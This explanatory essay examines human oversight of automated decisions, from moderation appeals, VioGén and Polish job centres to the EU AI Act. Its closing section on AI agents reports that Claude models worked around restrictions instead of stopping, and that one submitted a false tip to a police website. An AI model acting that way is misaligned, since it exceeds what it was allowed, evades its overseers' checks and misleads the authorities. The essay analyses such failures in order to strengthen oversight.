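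Both could be right, since a model that does better on average can still do worse on satire or in a fast-moving war. Meta trains the models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models may also repeat the reviewers' mistakes. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Board's co-chairs welcomed the potential benefits but asked Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

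### What appeals can and can't show

The EU's Digital Services Act limits how far a platform can automate appeals. Users can complain to the platform for at least six months after a decision, including a decision to leave up something they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so a reviewer could approve an AI's answer within seconds, and such a quick review may add very little.

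In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will keep making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In the EU, platforms also may not use automation alone to decide appeals about individual posts.

A user who loses can take the case to a certified dispute body, but its ruling does not bind the platform. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that it had ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions. That figure included cases the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the post.

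An appeal body can overturn half the decisions it reviews even when the platform gets far fewer than half of its decisions wrong, if users are more likely to appeal wrongful removals than correct ones. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them by mistake. If one in five users appeals after a wrongful removal and one in 50 after a correct one, there are 20,000 justified appeals and 18,000 unjustified ones. An appeal body that always decides correctly would then overturn 53 percent of the removals it reviews, although only 10 percent of all removals were mistakes.

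The reversal rate could also be lower than the error rate. If users whose posts the platform wrongly removed gave up, while persistent spammers always appealed, appeal bodies would see mostly correct removals. A change in who appeals can therefore change the reversal rate even when decisions are no better or worse. In Meta's queue for listed users, the share of findings that reviewers reversed ranged from 30 to 90 percent within about a year.

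Reversals are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating a platform's overall error rate. If most successful appeals concern breast cancer photographs, for example, the platform knows which classifier to repair. To estimate the overall rate, it has to check a random sample of all posts, including those that nobody flagged.

### Christchurch and the wrong reporting category

Averages are a poor guide to how moderation handles rare posts, such as video of a massacre. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the first attack live on Facebook. Within days, Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, said that fewer than 200 people had watched live and none of them had reported it. The first report had arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended.

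Facebook had a fast route for reports about live and recent broadcasts, but only if the user chose suicide as the reason. The people who reported this video chose other reasons, so their reports went through different procedures. Facebook removed the video after New Zealand police contacted the company. By then about 4,000 people had seen it, and others had begun to spread copies. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, and about 300,000 of those had got past its filters.

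Facebook had designed its fast route for the emergency it knew best. A better rule would have sent any report of violence in a recent broadcast to the same team. The first report came too late for this rule to have stopped the shooting at the first mosque, but the rule might have slowed the spread of copies of the video.

Facebook's software, which was much weaker than current AI, had not flagged the video because it had been trained on too few examples of such attacks. Rosen reasonably argued that if the software had been more sensitive, reviewers could have missed the real emergency among thousands of flagged video game broadcasts, which look similar.

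### The Tumbler Ridge warning

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, and the warning reached people who could act on it. Over several days, the user had described scenarios of gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

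About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders declined. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that OpenAI's threshold for contacting police was a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the account to police but found that it did not meet the threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI banned the account instead.

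In February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which confirmed the contact in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

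The software and the first reviewers passed the case up to people with the power to call the police. It went no further because of the threshold, or the way the leaders applied it. A threshold that requires a plan will miss someone who is dangerous but has not described one. The ban also kept the company from learning anything from later messages on that account.

Later that month OpenAI said it had changed its policy, and that the new policy would have led it to send the messages to police. It promised further steps to satisfy the Canadian government, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It is easy to write a rule that catches a case once the outcome is known, so a harder test of the new policy is how many harmless users it also reports to police.

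### How many needless reports is one warning worth?

Very few people who write about violence go on to kill anyone, so most reports will be needless even under a good rule. In an invented example, a company flags 20,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and one belongs to a future attacker. Specialists can narrow the list to 500 accounts, with an 80 percent chance that the attacker is among them.

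| Accounts reported | Chance of including the attacker | Police time at four hours each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 hours |
| The specialists' 500 | 80% | 2,000 hours |
| All 20,000 | 100% | 80,000 hours |

Reporting the 500 takes about 625 reports for each attacker identified. That is worthwhile if failing to report an attacker is more than about 625 times as bad as a needless report, and most people would probably agree that it is. Reporting the other 19,500 as well takes about 97,500 reports for each further attacker. This is much harder to defend, and the extra reports could make the important ones easy to miss.

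A report also helps only if the police can act on it. If they could prevent half of the attacks they heard about, both ratios would double. They might prevent more when they have information the company lacks, such as earlier calls to the same address or a record of gun ownership. A message that looks ambiguous to OpenAI might alarm police who have such information, which is a reason for OpenAI not to require certainty before telling them.

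Needless reports also cause harm. Armed officers might arrive at the home of a teenager who was writing a story, and people with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with anyone if they expect the police to visit. A company could reduce this harm by sending weaker cases to a police desk that checks existing records before any officers visit.

The Digital Services Act already sets a lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI's old one. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the crime has not happened yet. It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

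The Oversight Board has also urged platforms to coordinate about accounts that credibly threaten violence, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). This could help when a banned user moves to another service, but if one company wrongly suspects an innocent person, other platforms could come to suspect them too. OpenAI could help outsiders judge its new threshold by publishing how many users it reports to the police and how many of those reports the police found useful.

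## Which institutional rules encourage or suppress justified objections?

Few institutions forbid staff to object to an AI's recommendation, but many make objecting more expensive than agreeing. The operator's own costs can also differ from the patient's or the customer's. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs the operator f in blame and regret, rejecting a right one costs r, and recording or defending an override costs k. If p is again the chance that the AI is wrong, overriding is cheaper for the operator only when:

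p > (r + k) / (r + f)

Suppose an operator loses f by following a wrong recommendation, r by overriding a right one, and k in effort by overriding at all. If f and r are both 5 and overriding takes no effort, an operator who considers only these losses will override when the AI is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. If a form and a phone call add 2, that threshold rises to 70 percent. Once k reaches f, the operator would never override, even when certain that the AI was wrong. Caring about the patient raises f, so many nurses will object anyway, but the extra effort still falls on them.

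### Paperwork and approvals

Two randomised trials of medical software, neither involving AI, show how much doctors' decisions can change when software adds friction. In one, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Doctors dropped the order after 57 percent of the alerts, compared with about 14 percent in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

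Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested a milder rule, which required clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for a cold or similar infection to type a reason that would appear in the patient's record. Unjustified prescriptions fell from 23 to 5 percent of visits, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the comparison clinics.

Requiring a typed reason helped because it mostly discouraged bad prescriptions. The same requirement will do harm where the people who override are usually right. Requiring a supervisor's approval is a stronger version of this rule, though Allegheny County's child-welfare workers still closed many cases that their tool labelled mandatory. An institution should find out how often overrides are right before making them harder. It could also ask for a short reason after a random sample of agreements, so that staff can't avoid the work by agreeing.

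### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system, much simpler than modern AI, to sort unemployed people into three profiles. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) explains that the system assigned up to eight points for each of about two dozen pieces of information, such as age, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. A third of unemployed people ended up in profile III, which let them apply for only a few kinds of help.

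Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but the rules made it difficult to change a profile. Clerks also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles.

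That figure probably understates how often they disagreed. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could do this by choosing different answers in the interview, without recording an override. This may help one person, but it makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is, because the records show the clerk agreeing with it.

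In an official evaluation, 44 percent of Polish job centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the tool was unconstitutional, and the government stopped using the tool in 2019. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the system, found that policy, workplace organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how well staff could oversee it, so training them to resist automation bias would have addressed only part of the problem.

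### A risk score that police can only raise

Spain's police use VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. After a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form, and the system adds up the weighted answers to assign a risk level. Officers may raise that level but not lower it, according to the *VioGén Adversarial Audit* (2024) by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms.

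The one-way rule makes sense if leaving a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe. But each risk level carries compulsory protection measures, so an officer who raises the level creates work for a unit that may already be short of staff. According to the audit, officers kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study, but officials gave The New York Times a similar one a decade later.

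If a system is right 95 percent of the time, a perfect overseer will agree with it 95 percent of the time, so agreeing that often doesn't prove that the officers were careless. To judge that, researchers would have to check whether the scores the officers raised were the ones that were too low.

Some VioGén risk scores were clearly too low. At least 247 women had been killed by 2024 after a VioGén assessment, according to the New York Times investigation carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A judicial review examined 98 of those killings, and VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 women at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247, which seems to be an error, since 247 is the total number of deaths and not the number reviewed.

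According to figures in the Eticas audit, the two lowest levels also contained 87 percent of active cases in 2021. If both sets of figures are typical, women at the higher levels were about five times as likely to be killed as women at the lower ones, despite getting more police protection, so the score contained useful information. But more than half of the women in the review had been at the levels with the least protection, where an officer's doubt could have made the most difference.

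Spain's interior ministry rejected the audit. Ministry sources told elDiario.es that it lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. This is a reasonable criticism of the audit's interview-based conclusions, but the 95 percent figure did not come from the interviews.

A new protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. It reduces the levels to four and keeps the one-way rule. Officers may raise a score when they see signs of danger that the form does not cover. If they cannot provide the required protection, they must tell whoever can assign more staff and record this in the system. This last rule could matter most because it gives officers a way to respond to a staff shortage other than leaving the score low.

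### Targets for agreement and speed

A target for agreement with an AI system can leave its operator almost no discretion. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The suit alleges that the company limited employees' freedom to depart from the predictions and disciplined or fired those who missed its targets, according to TurnTo23's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days.

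For a 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had practically no room to disagree. If it applied to a team's average, staff could give one patient more time only by giving another less.

UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only as "a guide". It told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool for coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to produce documents about the algorithm (Health Law Weekly, *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details*, 2026), at least partly granting the families' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the two sides were still disputing whether the company could add a new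 defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

The suit's most quoted claim, that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, is much weaker than the evidence about targets. It is based on the share of appeals that patients won, but only 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. If nine in ten of those appeals succeed, that is about 1.8 wrongful denials per 1,000 policyholders, and the denials that nobody appealed could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

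Targets can suppress objections even when they don't explicitly require staff to agree with a system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax and welfare records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. Employees had the power to stop a bad debt notice, but the EDPS reports that managers rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees issued them without a proper review.

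Time quotas can discourage justified objections. If a reviewer must finish 60 cases in an eight-hour day, each case gets eight minutes. An objection that takes 24 minutes to investigate and write up uses the time for three cases, so a reviewer who takes that care looks less productive than one who doesn't. A manager could fix this by counting a documented objection as three cases, but would then have to check that reviewers were not inventing objections to meet the quota.

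Removing targets may not be enough. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from a fair AI and some with advice from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice, and they tended to put their employer's interests first, even when nobody had told them to.

### Who gets the blame

Mock jurors punish radiologists for disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found.

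| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |

The participants read a short summary online and did not deliberate, so their answers are not predictions of real verdicts. But a radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to recall patients even when the AI's flag is probably false. Liability pushes mostly toward recalls, because an AI that also missed the problem gave the radiologist little or no protection compared with using no AI. Patients are also more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary scan. Liability is therefore likely to produce more false alarms rather than more agreement with the AI in general.

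Jurors were more forgiving of the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, telling them that half of the AI's flags were false reduced the share who sided with the patient from 73 to about 49 percent. The reduction in the cancer case was small enough to be due to chance. Recording the false-alarm rate beside each flag would be an easy precaution and would also help the radiologist decide whether to follow the flag.

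An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found a similar penalty for treatment decisions. Mock jurors judged doctors more favourably if they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than if they rejected it. Doctors got no comparable benefit from rejecting advice to give unusual care.

Institutions can blame people more readily for overriding an AI than for deferring to it. The log records who overrode a recommendation and when, while a deferral looks like ordinary work. If managers use the log for discipline, they will mostly find people who overrode the AI. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crushes to protect the passengers. Managers who investigate mistaken overrides should examine harmful deferrals just as closely, including whether the operator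 had the time and information to object.

### Do speaking-up methods work?

Aviation has the longest experience with teaching people to challenge their superiors. In 1994, US accident investigators reviewed 37 serious airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 involving crew errors. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge someone else's mistake. By then, airlines had begun to teach crew resource management, which trains captains to invite objections and junior pilots to voice them. Many also adopted the two-challenge rule, under which a pilot who gets no adequate answer to two challenges takes over the controls.

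Crew training changes behaviour, and there is good evidence that it leads crew members to speak up more. Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies and found that pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and often worked together better afterwards. They could not establish that it prevented accidents, because accidents are rare and have also declined thanks to better aircraft and warning systems, so the evidence for that effect is only indirect.

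Hospitals borrowed the same methods, with mixed results. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule between two simulated operations. In the second operation, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly, but did not improve at challenging nurses. The study had no comparison group, so practice alone may explain part of the gain. Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised experiment with 71 experienced anaesthetists and found that a workshop on speaking up made no detectable difference.

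In a common hospital script, staff first say they are concerned, then that they are uncomfortable, and finally that there is a safety issue. The best evidence that such techniques save lives comes from US veterans' hospitals, which taught surgical teams to challenge one another, hold briefings and use checklists. Neily and colleagues (2010) found that deaths after surgery fell by 18 percent in a year at 74 trained hospitals and by 7 percent at 34 not yet trained. The hospitals did not join at random, and the briefings may have helped more than the challenges.

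Protecting people who report mistakes produces more reports. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that shielded air traffic controllers from punishment for most honest mistakes they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to roughly 980 in the first year after the change. Nobody has isolated the effect on accidents. A report usually arrives too late to stop the error it describes, but it can expose a fault before that fault causes something worse.

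Letting people take objections past their superior can also bring out concerns that would otherwise lead to no action. Martha's Rule has done this in English hospitals, although its effect on deaths is unknown. The analyst who recognised the school in Minab had no such option.

There is little direct evidence that setting a deadline for answering objections, with a safe interim action, gets more people to speak up or reduces errors. The argument for doing so is that an objection loses much of its value if the disputed action goes ahead before anyone answers. The interim action matters more than the deadline. Meta's second cross-check queue had a time limit, but when time ran out, Meta applied the original penalty, probably often to harmless posts.

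All these methods help people who have already noticed a problem, while seeded test errors are meant to help people notice one. At airports, software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Rare targets are easy to miss. In a laboratory version of the task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent.

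In a later experiment, the same laboratory reduced these misses by giving people short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. The practice made them more willing to report a target, so they also raised more false alarms. More false alarms are worth accepting if fewer weapons are missed. Hospitals would have to be more careful, because a nurse who believes a fake sepsis alert might draw a patient's blood unnecessarily, but they could run the tests on old records instead.

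Feedback on each objection should help operators learn which of their doubts to trust, but researchers have mostly tested feedback on other kinds of work. A 2012 Cochrane review of 140 studies found that telling health professionals how well they were following recommended practice raised compliance by a median of 4.3 percentage points. This modest gain is not direct evidence that feedback improves objections.

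### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
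- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. A manager who banned overrides, as some did in Poland, would struggle to show that staff had the required authority. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review, or specify whom an overseer who doubts a recommendation should call or how quickly that person must answer.

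The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, the authorities most likely to use such systems.

The second check may add less than it seems to. Green cites research in which London police officers judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. If two officers each wrongly confirm 30 percent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 9 percent. But if the same blurred photographs mislead them both, the share could be close to 30 percent.

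These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Until then, people in the EU rely mainly on older data protection law, which restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation can't avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation on how to apply the law, quotes EU guidelines requiring oversight to be more than "a token gesture", but notes that nobody has fully defined meaningful oversight.

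### Does a duty to oversee legitimise bad systems?

Green argues that a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. This objection also applies to duties like these, unless overseers can reliably catch errors.

Green gives the example of a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court required a written warning about the program's flaws and said the score must not determine the sentence. It also upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that scores can improve sentences only by influencing judges, so there is no reason to use them if they may only confirm what judges would have done anyway.

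Some guidance tries to prevent rubber-stamping by not counting someone who nearly always agrees with the system as an overseer. Green replies that more overrides won't help if people usually override in the wrong cases. A quota for disagreement would be as mistaken as a target for agreement, because the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong.

There are several good replies to Green. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and meet standards for accuracy and data quality, so it does not rely on oversight alone. Green was writing about the Commission's proposal, before the Act became law. Field evidence, such as the child-welfare case that Green acknowledges, is also less bleak than the laboratory studies.

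Sterz and colleagues, whose work the EDPS summarises, propose four conditions for real oversight: a means to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Polish clerks often lacked the freedom to override, and Robodebt staff often lacked intentions that fit the role, so an inspector could have used this list to find the fault in either scheme. The list is not evidence that overseers who meet all four conditions catch enough errors.

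Johann Laux, another scholar the EDPS cites, assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. His proposals include written justifications for using a system, limited terms for supervisors, decisions by more than one person, and a right to challenge the result in court. The written justifications are close to Green's demand that agencies justify a system publicly before they use it.

Green's objection is strong against a law that only requires a human to be present, but much weaker against one that requires evidence that the human catches errors. Regulators could ask a deployer to plant known errors in test cases and report how many its overseers found and how many correct outputs they rejected. If the overseers did no better than chance, the deployer could not count them as a safeguard.

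### When an AI agent asks for approval

Users of AI agents that request permission before acting have to review the agent's proposed actions, often dozens of times a day. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93 percent of these requests. As with VioGén, a high approval rate may only mean that most requests were harmless. But a user who has approved hundreds of them in a row may miss a harmful one, much as an airport screener who has not seen a weapon for months may miss the next one.

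Asking users for permission less often is probably the best remedy. Anthropic found in 2025 that confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its own use. At that rate, a user who would have seen 100 requests a day, but can examine only 20 carefully, could examine all 16 that remain. If the sandbox doesn't contain the actions that no longer need permission, the user loses even the weak check that the requests provided.

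Requiring approval also fails if the agent never asks for it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic took two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

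A better-worded instruction to stop and ask might have prevented some of these actions, but only if the model recognised that it should stop. A technical block on sending anything to an outside website without a person's approval applies whether or not the model recognises this. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For agents that need the internet to do their work, the operator could allow reading by default, hold every submission to an outside site until someone approves it, and have someone check the logs daily for attempts to get around the block. A daily check would have found the false tip within a day instead of two months, if the person reading the log had recognised it.
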